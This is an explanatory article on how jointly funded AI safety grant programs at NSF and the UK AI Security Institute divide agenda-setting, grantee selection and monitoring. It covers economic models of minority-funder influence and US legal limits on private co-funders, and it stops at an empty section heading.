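# Who sets the agenda and picks the grantees in jointly funded AI safety programs

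## How a jointly funded grant program works and who decides what

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from behaving in harmful or unintended ways. Much of it happens inside AI companies, but researchers at universities and non-profit institutes depend largely on grants. Some grant programs are jointly funded, meaning that a government agency runs the program and a foundation, a company or another government adds money to it. A co-funder is any body that pays for part of a grant program run by another body. A minority funder is a co-funder that provides less than half of the program's money.

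Two public bodies run the main programs of this kind. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a federal agency that funds university research across the sciences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a research body within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Private funders include Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), an American grantmaker whose focus areas include risk from advanced AI. Much of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have also backed such programs, so companies that build AI systems help pay for outside research into the risks of those systems.

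Co-funders join mostly for practical reasons. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it gave money to AISI because the institute already had a grant process under way and many expert-reviewed proposals. Building an equivalent program from scratch would have taken OpenAI months, and researchers might have trusted it less. The co-funder's money lets AISI support more projects than its own budget allows.

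### One program from start to finish

The National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The program followed the usual order, and its first public step was a call, the document that invites proposals and sets out topics, rules and criteria (US agencies say "solicitation"). In the call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF offered $20 million over two fiscal years for research on systems with machine-learning components whose safety their designers could support with rigorous evidence.

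Before a call for proposals appears, the agency may have chosen the subject itself, a co-funder may have brought a topic along with its money, or the two may have agreed on one in private talks. Legislators can also influence the choice. The National Science Foundation's *NSF and philanthropic partners announce $16 million in funding* describes a program on responsible technology in which the agency and five philanthropic partners gave special weight to technologies that Congress had listed in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. For Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF wrote only that the program built on the "joint goals" of the three partners, so it is unclear whose idea it was. The UK AI Security Institute has named a team of outside expert advisors, mostly university professors, to guide the direction and research focus of its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems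 act as people intend.

The next step is writing the call, which determines which work within the subject can be funded. In the call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF ruled out proposals that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy on standard tasks. It also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, which many people would count as AI safety. Agency staff can draft a call alone, or a co-funder's staff can draft parts of it, comment on it or ask for changes. The published call has the private partners' logos and lists four NSF program directors as contacts, but no author is named.

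Eligibility rules and review criteria usually appear in the same document, though different people may control them. NSF accepted proposals from US universities and colleges and US non-profit research organizations, and allowed each researcher one proposal per deadline. It barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. All NSF programs use two criteria approved by the National Science Board, the agency's governing body: intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). No co-funder can change those two for a single program, but NSF added four more for this one. Applicants had to describe the learning components of their system, give a plain-language rationale for its safety, set out a safety plan and explain how they would validate the result. NSF returned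 proposals without review if they lacked a section on any of the four. Whoever drafts the additional criteria therefore has some influence on what applicants write and what reviewers look for.

The call also specified the number and size of grants. NSF planned to fund up to five smaller projects at each of two deadlines, with at most $800,000 apiece, and up to four larger ones with at most $1.5 million apiece. A full round at those maximums would total $10 million. Applicants for the larger grants had to promise experiments on an actual learning-enabled system, so purely theoretical projects could request at most $800,000.

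At NSF, the program officer, the agency employee who oversees the review and recommends which proposals to fund, then chooses the reviewers, usually three to ten outside experts for each proposal. Applicants may suggest reviewers or ask the agency to avoid certain people, but the program officer is free to ignore these requests. The private partners in this program could only observe, though in another program a co-funder might nominate reviewers or put its own staff on the panel.

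Outside experts judge the proposals against published criteria, a process NSF calls merit review. Each reviewer gives a rating and written comments. The ratings are advisory, and the program officer may recommend a proposal over one that scored higher. Some programs also reject many applicants before asking for full proposals. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* records more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and the coalition funded 60. About seven in eight applicants were therefore rejected on the basis of a short first-stage form, while more than half of those shortlisted were funded. A co-funder that wanted to affect the outcome would have had more proposals to influence at the first stage than at the last.

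The award decision is the final and binding choice of which proposals receive money. At NSF, a program officer recommends awards, a division director approves them, and a grants and agreements officer signs them. Only the grants and agreements officer can legally commit the agency's funds. NSF reserved the award decision to itself for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* reports eleven awards in the first round, two more than the nine a year that the agency had estimated. In a jointly funded program, a joint committee could make the award decision instead, or each funder could decide separately for its own money.

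The last step is monitoring, which gives the body in charge of it a say in how a project develops after selection is over. NSF grantees file a report each year and a final report when the grant ends, and NSF agreed to share information from these with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF delays further money if a report is missing but otherwise leaves grantees largely alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) monitors grantees more closely. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* provides for monthly payment in arrears, after grantees have reported on agreed milestones. Monitoring typically includes a monthly call with a research sponsor, the AISI researcher assigned to the project, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). If a project cannot finish, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back.

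### Three ways of joining money

In the simplest arrangement, the donor gives money to the agency. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to NSF, which would then "regrant the funds" to research projects. The university deals only with NSF and receives one grant with one set of conditions. Researchers see evidence of the private money mainly in the acknowledgment that NSF requires in publications, whose sample wording refers to funds "provided to the National Science Foundation" by the two partners. Because the donor signs no agreement with any researcher, it has to settle what it wants from the program with the agency beforehand, or raise it when the agency next asks for money.

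With separate awards, each funder makes its own payment to the same project. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon did this in their program on fairness in AI, which funded research on bias, transparency and accountability in AI systems. Under the first call, *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, applicants in 2019 submitted a single budget without regard to who would pay for what. NSF chose the projects, with no role for Amazon, and then gave Amazon the winners' names, institutions and budgets. The two funders told each team how they would split the cost, and the team revised its budget to match. NSF paid its part through an ordinary grant, and Amazon paid through its own contract or gift. Amazon then had a direct relationship with each grantee. Its researchers could advise a project if the grantee asked, and one of the two yearly meetings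 of grantees was to take place in Seattle, Amazon's home city.

Separate payment also makes the program's funding harder to trace. NSF's public award listings for the program show only the agency's portion, according to the National Science Foundation's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*. The total of those listings therefore leaves out Amazon's money.

In a coalition, the third arrangement, several funders draw on one pool of applications and each pays for projects within it. The Alignment Project works this way. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the project in July 2025 with over £15 million and invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to join by contributing grants, computing time or venture capital. Canada is the clearest example of a member funding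 its own part of the program. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) reported that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would give up to $1 million, through the research organization CIFAR, specifically for Canadian research. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported that four projects received that money, at up to $165,000 a year each. Two of the four went to Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, fellows of the Alberta institute Amii, which described them as recipients of CIFAR funding and as part of the Alignment Project (Amii, 2026).

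Applicants to a coalition fill in one form but may receive quite different terms. Only some members of the Alignment Project accept companies as applicants. A university gets a grant, while a company may get an investment in exchange for shares. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly and six to 24 months for the program in general. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, offered up to £5 million in computing credits, which cannot pay salaries. AISI also told applicants that each funder may score proposals by its own criteria, which gives coalition members a chance to influence selection that neither Open Philanthropy nor Amazon had at NSF. The basic procedure predates the coalition. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes the same two stages, with the same research sponsors, for a Challenge Fund that the institute opened in March 2025.

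OpenAI's contribution doesn't fit neatly into any of the three arrangements. The company belongs to the coalition, but it gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) with administrative help from the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI said the money did not influence the existing selection process and only let the program fund more of the projects that had already passed review. The dates support part of OpenAI's own account, since applications had closed in September 2025 and its backing became public only in February 2026.

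### The main programs and their shares

The table lists the four programs with the most complete public figures. Two, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and the Alignment Project, are about AI safety in the narrow sense. Fairness in AI covers a related subject, and Responsible Design, Development and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT) covers AI alongside biotechnology and disaster prevention.

| Program | Dates | Funders | Total | Known shares of co-funders |
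|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI | Calls 2019 to 2021, awards 2020 to 2022 | NSF, Amazon | About $20 million planned | Amazon about $10 million (50%) |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Call February 2023, deadlines May 2023 and January 2024 | NSF, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Good Ventures | $20 million anticipated | Open Philanthropy $5 million (25%) |
| ReDDDoT | First focus areas set for 2024 | NSF, Ford Foundation, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Pivotal Ventures, Siegel Family Endowment, Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation | $16 million | Not stated at launch |
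| Alignment Project | Launched July 2025, first awards February 2026 | AISI and 15 others, among them OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and CIFAR | Over £27 million | OpenAI £5.6 million (about 21%) |

Amazon and the NSF were equal funders of Fairness in AI. Each planned to contribute about $10 million over three years, according to Henry Kautz, the NSF division director in charge of the program, in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*. Final spending may have differed. The last group of awards, in 2022, went to 13 projects, according to Amazon Science, the company's research website.

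Open Philanthropy's 25% share is also an estimate. It assumes that the $20 million in the call included the gift. If the gift was added to that amount, the share would be 20%. No later Open Philanthropy grant to the program is known.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the total for the Alignment Project and OpenAI's share. OpenAI paid about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million added after the launch. The British government's contribution and most other members' contributions are not public, so these figures don't show whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) itself pays a majority. A second round was due to open in summer 2026, but AISI has since written in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

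Companies also fund AI research through larger National Science Foundation (NSF) programs. Capital One and Intel were among the partners in NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*. The call was for whole research institutes, and "Strengthening AI" was one of its themes.

Power over a jointly funded program could come from providing the money, choosing the grantees, or writing the call for proposals. If it depends on money, Amazon should have had about twice as much influence over Fairness in AI as Open Philanthropy had over Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. If it depends on choosing the grantees, neither funder had any, because NSF kept that decision in both programs. If it depends on writing the call, a funder that provided a quarter of the money or less could shape a whole program before the first proposal arrived, provided that the agency let it help with the draft.

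## What economic theory says a minority funder can achieve

Economists have no standard model of a grant program with a public agency and a private co-funder, but they have modeled similar situations. School boards put budgets to a vote, aid donors pay for projects that a ministry might have funded anyway, managers depend on staff who know more than they do, and interest groups lobby the same official. These models differ on who holds the power, but in most of them a funder's share of the money matters less than the terms on which it pays.

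### An offer to take or leave

Agenda setting is control over which proposals come up for a decision. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body, such as a school board, that has the sole power to propose a budget. Residents then vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a fall-back level fixed by law, for instance zero or last year's amount. Because nobody else can propose a budget, the board can ask for the largest one that a majority still prefers to the fall-back. The worse the fall-back is for residents, the more the board can ask for.

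The same reasoning applies to a call for proposals. Suppose possible calls lie on a line from 0 to 10, where a call at 0 includes none of the co-funder's favorite questions and a call at 10 includes nothing else. The agency likes 4 best, the co-funder likes 9 best, and each judges any other call by its distance from that favorite. The co-funder offers its money for a call it has written, which the agency can accept or refuse. If refusing would leave the agency with no program, which it considers as bad as a call at 0, it accepts any call up to 8, because 0 and 8 are both four steps from its favorite. The co-funder therefore asks for 8. Now suppose the agency could run a smaller call alone, and values that as highly as a joint call at 3. Since 3 is only one step from its favorite, it accepts nothing above 5.

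In general, an agency with favorite *a* and a fallback *r* below it accepts texts up to 2*a* − *r*. The co-funder asks for its own favorite if the agency would accept it, and otherwise asks for 2*a* − *r*. A co-funder whose favorite is 7 would get 7 in the first case and still get only 5 in the second.

The size of the contribution isn't in this formula and matters only through the agency's fall-back, meaning how much worse off the agency would be without the money. A co-funder that pays a tenth of the cost has great leverage if the program would collapse without that money, while one that pays 45% has little if the agency would go ahead at half the scale. Without Open Philanthropy's gift, NSF would still have had at least $15 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. That is a good fall-back if NSF wanted the program anyway, but a poor one if the gift was the reason for starting it.

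Romer and Rosenthal also found that most voters may be better off when the board can levy some tax without asking them, because a guaranteed minimum weakens the threat of getting nothing. By the same logic, even a small budget line reserved for AI safety would strengthen an agency's position in talks with a co-funder, and budget cuts weaken the agency's position. Widder (2026) calculates in *IMHO* that NSF's six older research directorates lost 16% of their money between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, even though the whole research account stayed at about $7.2 billion. The next budget is also uncertain. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators, unlike the House, have proposed a modest increase for NSF. These totals are only weak evidence about AI safety funding, since NSF could protect safety research while cutting other fields.

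The model fits grant programs badly in one respect, because it lets only one party propose. Agency staff often write the call, and then the co-funder must accept or reject it. Suppose the co-funder values its next-best use of the money only as much as a call at 3. The agency can then offer its own favorite, 4, and still get the money. If the co-funder values its next-best use as much as a call at 7, it refuses anything lower. An agency that can run its own call at 3 won't go beyond 5, so in that case there is no joint program.

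The 1978 model also has a single vote, and the board knows exactly what voters will accept. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) covers uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections. Uncertainty and repetition are normal in grant-making. A co-funder that overestimates how badly the agency needs it may ask for too much and get nothing. A threat to walk away is also less believable from a funder that hopes to work with the agency again.

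### Earmarks, and the money they free

A co-funder may leave the text alone and instead earmark its money, which means requiring that it go only to a named topic, track or type of grantee. An earmark can fail because money is fungible, meaning that the recipient can offset a gift for one purpose by moving its own money to another.

In this example, an agency has 10 units of money and wants to spend 60% of its budget on topic A and 40% on topic B, however large that budget becomes. The table shows how it responds to different offers from a co-funder that cares about B.

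| Offer | Agency's own money on A and B | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 6 and 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 units, no conditions | 7.8 and 2.2 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 units, only for B | 7.8 and 2.2 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 units for B, if the agency adds 3 | 7 and 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 units for B, if the agency keeps its own 4 there | 6 and 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 units, only for B | 10 and 0 | 10 | 8 |

An earmark of 3 has the same result as a gift with no conditions, because the agency pays for most of B with the co-funder's money and moves 1.8 units of its own to A. A required match of 3 increases spending on B, because the agency would otherwise have put only 2.2 units of its own into B, but a match of 2 would change nothing.

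An unmatched earmark binds only when the gift exceeds the total the agency wants to spend on B. With a gift of *g*, the agency wants to spend 0.4 × (10 + *g*) on B, so the earmark binds when *g* is more than about 6.7. At that point the co-funder provides 6.7 of 16.7 units, or 40% of the total, the same share the agency wants B to have. In general, an unmatched earmark changes the allocation only if the co-funder's share of all the money exceeds the share the agency would have given the topic anyway. A minority funder can therefore steer money toward topics the agency cares little about. If the agency wanted to spend only 10% on B, any earmark above about 1.1 units would bind.

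Much then depends on which budget the agency can rearrange. Open Philanthropy's $5 million was a large part of one program but less than 0.1% of a research account of about $7 billion. If NSF would have spent that much on the safety of learning systems anyway, it could have used the gift to pay for that work and spent its own money elsewhere. On a strict reading of the model, NSF's own spending on the program suggests that the earmark did not make it fund more safety research than it wanted, since it would otherwise have cut its own contribution first. That inference fails if NSF promised its contribution in return for the gift, because the gift would then have worked as a matching grant. Similarly, Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project, which could go only to Canadian research, changed the selection only if the other funders would have supported fewer Canadian projects without it.

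Matching can also work by lowering the price of research on B. If a co-funder adds one unit for every unit the agency spends on B, that research costs the agency half as much. The agency in the example still spends 4 of its own units on B and the co-funder adds 4, so B receives 8. A plain gift of 4 would have brought B only to 5.6. *The Flypaper Effect* (Inman, 2008), a review of research on grants to local governments, draws the same distinction between matching aid, which lowers a price, and lump-sum aid, which only adds to income.

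A co-funder that can set the match as a final offer has even more power. Suppose the agency has 10 units to spend and its satisfaction is A^0.6 × B^0.4, a standard formula that yields a 60/40 split at any budget. With no gift, its satisfaction is 5.10. If the co-funder offers 3 units for B on condition that the agency put 6 of its own into B, the program has 4 for A and 9 for B. This raises the agency's satisfaction to 5.53, so it accepts. It would refuse a required match of 7, which would lower its satisfaction to 4.86. A funder that pays 23% of the money could thus raise topic B from 40% of the program to 69%. This works only if the agency has no other partner and the co-funder can check that the match is real.

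It is difficult to check whether an agency has kept its promise, because an agency that promises 4 units for B can relabel existing projects to reach that figure. Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu explain in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* that aid donors have the same problem. A donor can use past budgets to estimate what a government would have spent without aid, and demand that the aid be added to that amount. But governments' own revenue changes from year to year, several donors may fund the same sector without coordinating, and some aid never passes through the budget. NSF's recent cuts create the first of these difficulties, because a fall in its other spending on AI safety could result from the cuts or from a co-funder's gift.

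The evidence from foreign aid is mixed. Using data on 14 developing countries from 1971 to 1990, Feyzioglu and colleagues found that governments that received cheap loans for agriculture, education or energy reduced their own spending in those sectors. Loans for transport and communication were spent fully as donors intended. The sectoral data covered only loans, so grants might have different effects. Devarajan and Swaroop's *The implications of foreign aid fungibility for development assistance* also reports that aid often replaces spending that governments would have undertaken anyway. A later paper, *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, separates aid that governments record in their budgets from aid that they do not, and finds that mixing the two biases the estimates. Amazon paid Fairness in AI grantees separately, outside NSF's budget, while Open Philanthropy's gift went through NSF, so a comparison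 of the two would need to account for that difference.

Research on local government gives more reason to think that earmarks work. In theory, a town should treat a grant much like extra income for its residents and pass most of it on as lower taxes. In most of the studies that Inman reviews, an extra dollar of residents' income raised public spending by 2 to 5 cents, while a dollar of grants raised it by 30 cents to a full dollar. Economists call this the flypaper effect, because money sticks where it hits. The closest case to an earmark is US states' income from a legal settlement with tobacco companies. Each dollar of it raised spending on tobacco control by about 20 cents, while a dollar of ordinary income raised it by almost nothing. But the effect can fade. Federal education aid raised school districts' spending dollar for dollar in the first year, but within three years the districts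 had offset most of the increase by cutting local taxes. A program with one or two rounds of awards might end before its agency had adjusted. None of this work covers research agencies or the scientists who must decide whether to follow earmarked money, though other studies have measured how scientists respond.

### Knowing more than the body that decides

A co-funder that knows the subject better than the agency might influence a program without bargaining. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal holds the right to decide and a subordinate may suggest a project. Each can spend effort to find out which projects are good. If the principal finds out, she picks her own favorite; otherwise she approves the subordinate's suggestion,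 because a blind choice could be much worse.

A co-funder that suggests topics or wording can play the part of an agency's subordinate, even though it isn't one. Suppose the agency has a 30% chance of knowing which of several research topics best serves its aims, and the co-funder's specialists have an 80% chance of knowing which best serves theirs. The agency makes its own choice 30% of the time. It follows the co-funder in 80% of the remaining cases, which is 56% of all cases, and in the other 14% nobody has a topic to propose. The co-funder therefore chooses the topic more often than the agency does, without having a vote and regardless of how much it pays. If the agency hires specialists and raises its own chance of knowing to 70%, it follows the co-funder only 24% of the time.

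The agency can reasonably defer to its co-funder as long as their aims overlap. If the co-funder's favorite topic gives the agency half the benefit of its own favorite, following the advice raises the agency's expected benefit from 30% to 58% of the maximum. The argument fails if a suggestion might do the agency real harm, because the agency would then be better off funding nothing. The argument is also weaker if the agency can learn from others, such as reviewers, but reviewers normally arrive after the agency has published the call. An agency that consults no other experts while drafting the call therefore depends more on its co-funder at that stage than when it selects grantees.

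Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority away from the person with the right to decide. A manager overloaded with subordinates cannot examine each proposal as closely. Urgency has a similar effect, so a draft call that reaches a program officer shortly before a deadline is likely to pass with few changes. A principal who expects good suggestions also spends less effort checking them. But a subordinate who fears being overruled may withhold knowledge, so a co-funder with unusual aims might tell the agency less about the field than one whose aims the agency shares.

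The model treats knowledge as all or nothing. It also leaves out money from the subordinate, which a co-funder does provide. A party other than the agency can also hold the right to decide. In a coalition, a member without its own experts may hold formal authority over its contribution and still follow AISI's assessments.

### Several funders with different aims

In economics, common agency is a situation in which several parties try to influence the same decision-maker. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) distinguishes cases in which the parties choose a shared agent from cases in which an agent's decisions affect them whether they like it or not. Members of a coalition chose to join it, but NSF also answers to bodies that no co-funder chose. Federal records described in FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026)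 show that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, initiated terminations of NSF grants, and indicate that the White House flagged awards to cut. A private partner trying to influence NSF competes with that kind of pressure.

How well the funders do depends partly on what they can observe. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models a setting in which each party offers the decision-maker a list of payments, one for each possible choice, and everyone can see which choice follows. Suppose funder X values a call on its own topic at 10, a mixed call at 7 and a call on funder Y's topic at 0. Y's values are the mirror image, and the agency has no preference. The mixed call has the highest total value, 14, and the agency chooses it if both funders' offers reflect how much they prefer one call to another. Each funder then pays 3,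 so the agency gains 6 from their disagreement. If both had liked the mixed call best, neither would have needed to pay to influence the choice. The outcome can be worse if each funder offers money only for its own topic, because the mixed call then attracts no offers.

In this model, a funder also has more influence if it can cheaply provide something the agency values. If each unit Y spends is worth three units to the agency, Y's preferences count three times as much. The mixed call then scores 7 + 21 = 28 and Y's own topic scores 30, so Y gets its favorite. Computing credits could work this way, since a cloud company can probably supply spare capacity for less than researchers would pay. *Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, 1997) extends the theory to more general preferences and applies it to government policy.

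Free riding appears when funders can't see what the agency does and must reward results instead. Each funder then bears the full cost of encouraging more effort but gets only its own share of the benefit. If more careful monitoring of grantees cost 4 and was worth 1 to each of 16 funders, they would together gain a net 12, but no single funder would have a reason to pay for it. Bernheim and Whinston show that an intermediary between the funders and the agency can solve this problem if the funders cannot also deal with the agency directly. The text of a call for proposals is public, but the care put into review and monitoring is mostly hidden, so a large coalition should find it easier to agree on a good call than to secure careful work afterwards.

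### What documents and data could confirm

If take-it-or-leave-it offers determine the outcome, a co-funder should change a call most where the agency had no program on the subject and no money set aside for one. Drafts and letters from before the agreement would show who proposed the text and whether the agency was ready to go ahead alone. Without those papers, a weaker test is to compare the call with the agency's earlier and later calls on the same subject. NSF's plans may supply new cases. In the September statement *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) wrote that the agency is consolidating its funding opportunities and that programs that turn discoveries into applications will use industry cost-share "where appropriate". When NSF fixes a partner's share in advance, the agency makes the offer, not the partner.

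If funding is fungible and an agency offsets an earmark, its other awards on the same topic should fall after the gift arrives, or grow more slowly than awards in neighboring fields. A list of the joint program's grants can't reveal this, because those grants could closely follow the co-funder's wishes whether or not the agency made the offset. The agreement between the funders would show whether the agency had to match the gift, and past budgets would show whether the required amount exceeded what the agency was already spending.

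Real authority is harder to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and looking at whom the decisions benefit. They warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the suggestion, so a low count can mean either that superiors defer or that subordinates censor themselves. The equivalent for a grant program is to compare a co-funder's comments on the draft call with the published version. The agency should adopt more of those comments when it has few specialists. AISI employs researchers in the field it funds, so its partners should have less influence of this kind than partners of an agency new to AI safety.

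If common agency describes coalitions well, calls with many funders should cover a wider mix of topics than calls with one partner, and funders with strong separate aims should ask for their own tracks. Monitoring spending per grant should fall as the number of funders grows, unless one member pays for it. The close monitoring in the Alignment Project, which has 16 funders, seems to count against that last prediction, but AISI may value monitoring enough to do it alone.

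## What US law lets a private co-funder do in review and awards

How much a co-funder can gain by bargaining depends partly on what the agency may lawfully promise. For NSF, the limits come from a clause on donations in its statute and from general laws on contracting, grant review, conflicts of interest and advisory committees. Congress and the agencies wrote most of these with contractors, officials or lobbyists in mind, so we often have to infer how they apply to donors.

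### Donations to the National Science Foundation

A federal agency generally cannot keep and spend outside money without permission from Congress, since it could otherwise escape congressional control of its budget. Congress gave NSF that permission in 42 U.S.C. 1870(f). NSF may "receive and use funds donated by others" if donors give them "without restriction other than that they be used in furtherance of" at least one of the foundation's "general purposes". In 2007 Congress added an exception for gifts to "specific prize competitions" in basic research. It amended the section again in 2022 but did not change the donation clause, which had the same wording in March 2026.

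On a strict reading, a gift that NSF may spend only on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems violates this clause. Supporting scientific research is one of NSF's general purposes, but the safety of machine-learning systems is only one research topic. The 2007 exception supports the strict reading, because Congress would have had little need for it if donors could already name a specific use. The exception doesn't cover Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, because the program offered research grants and no prize.

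The gift could still have been lawful. NSF may have decided on the program itself and then accepted money with no binding condition, while the donor relied on the agency's announced plans. NSF could also read "general purposes" loosely enough to cover any field it supports. Or it could rely on the opening words of section 1870, which let it do "all things necessary" for its mission, or on its power to make contracts and "other arrangements" for research. That last argument is the weakest, because courts usually let a specific limit override a general power. It is unclear which of these NSF relied on for Open Philanthropy's $5 million.

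If the money came with no binding condition, Open Philanthropy had no legal way to hold NSF to the topic. In that case, it had to trust NSF to honor the earmark, and its main sanction if NSF didn't was to refuse the next request. The clause also doesn't provide for refunds if an agency changes its plans.

A donor that wants enforceable conditions has a reason to prefer separate awards, because it can avoid section 1870(f) by not giving the money to NSF. Amazon paid its part of Fairness in AI through its own contracts and gifts, so it could set its own terms for that part.

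### Decisions reserved for federal officials

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, or FAIR Act, requires agencies to list the work that people outside government could do. The list leaves out inherently governmental functions, which the act defines as those "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform them. These functions include committing the United States to a contract and controlling the spending of federal funds, whether or not Congress appropriated them. The definition normally excludes "providing advice, opinions, recommendations, or ideas" to officials.

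In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the White House office that sets contracting policy, applied this definition in Policy Letter 11-01. The letter's list of inherently governmental functions included selecting grant recipients, negotiating the scope of their work, monitoring their performance and determining federal program priorities. A co-funder therefore cannot decide who is awarded money that NSF holds, even if the co-funder donated it. A formal veto over individual awards would be hard to defend for the same reason.

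Outsiders may still do much of the preparation. For example, the letter allowed contractors to draft policy documents if the agency supervised them more closely than usual. Neither text covers donors, who don't work for the agency under contract, or defines when deferring to advice becomes handing over the decision. An official who knows little about AI safety and approves every project on a co-funder's list has still formally made the choice. The letter's remedy was for agencies to keep enough skilled employees to control their own work, and Aghion and Tirole's model of real authority supports the same remedy.

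### Who may judge proposals

Government-wide rules require merit review for discretionary awards, in which an agency chooses among applicants. Unless a statute prohibits it, the agency "must design and execute a merit review process" that is objective and follows the agency's written standards (2 CFR 200.205, *Federal agency review of merit of proposals*, eCFR text as of July 2026). Those standards should state how many people take part and give a diverse group the opportunity to do so. The call for proposals must describe the process or refer to a description of it.

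This rule prevents NSF from adopting a donor's list of grantees without a review. But it sets no minimum number of reviewers, doesn't require them to come from outside government and doesn't make the agency follow their scores. It also doesn't exclude a co-funder's employees, so NSF could use Amazon scientists as reviewers if its written standards allowed this. A general description in the call might not reveal where they worked. The rule covers only federal awards, so a company that pays grantees separately may choose who gets its money however it likes.

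Review panels also come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which applies when an agency sets up or uses a group to get collective advice. Such a committee needs a charter, a federal official to oversee its meetings and a membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The act also calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence by "any special interest". Committee meetings are normally public, but NSF closes its proposal panels to protect confidential and personal information. A panel made up mostly of one co-funder's staff would be hard to reconcile with the balance requirement, but giving the co-funder a single seat probably would not be. The act doesn't cover experts who each send in a written review, because they give individual advice.

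The criminal law on conflicts of interest, 18 U.S.C. 208, is stricter but narrower. A federal employee may not take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects their own finances or those of certain others, including a spouse or an outside employer. Giving advice counts as taking part. The ban also covers special government employees, whom an agency appoints for at most 130 days a year. An Amazon scientist with such an appointment could not review a proposal that affected Amazon's finances unless an exemption or waiver applied. The statute does not cover reviewers without a government appointment, who are subject only to the agency's own conflict rules.

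Section 208 has little effect on foundations because it covers only financial interests, and a foundation usually earns nothing from the research it supports. An employee who is convinced that one approach to AI safety deserves most of the money has a strong interest in the outcome, but the law does not cover that kind of interest.

A foundation could also, in principle, lend NSF an expert who stayed on the foundation's payroll. Section 1870(h) of NSF's statute allows the agency to use "voluntary and uncompensated personnel". Federal law generally prohibits outsiders from paying officials for their government work, but exempts people who serve without government pay. Section 208 would probably apply to the expert, and the rule on inherently governmental functions would still limit what an outsider could decide.

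### Suggestions before a call is published

None of these laws stops a co-funder from suggesting topics or giving NSF a draft call. Section 1870(f) restricts the terms of a gift, so the two sides could agree on a text first and the donor could then give without conditions. Under the FAIR Act, offering ideas and recommendations is not an inherently governmental function. Officials must determine the program's priorities themselves, but they can do so by adopting someone else's draft. The merit review rule concerns applications, which arrive only after the call is published. Section 208 applies to people in government service, not to the company or foundation that talks to them.

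If NSF convened the five philanthropic partners of its responsible technology program to agree on joint advice about a call, the group might fall under the advisory committee law. But the Supreme Court has read that law narrowly. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), it held that the law did not cover an American Bar Association committee that the Justice Department regularly consulted about possible judges. Funders who formed their own group and sent NSF its conclusions would have a similar defense.

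Purchasing rules are stricter about drafting. When a grantee buys goods or services with federal money, 2 CFR 200.319 excludes any contractor that drafted the specifications from competing. NSF similarly barred the private partners' employees from joining proposals in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Both measures address the risk that someone will write the rules in order to win the money, but a co-funder wants to influence what other people study, and a ban on competing doesn't prevent that.

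These laws don't require NSF to publish a co-funder's suggestions or name the people who drafted a call. Researchers and journalists could request the correspondence under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies may withhold internal deliberations, but in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to letters from outside parties pursuing their own interests. A co-funder's comments on a draft may therefore be easier to obtain than the staff's discussion of them, although NSF could still withhold confidential business information.

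### Political review of calls and awards

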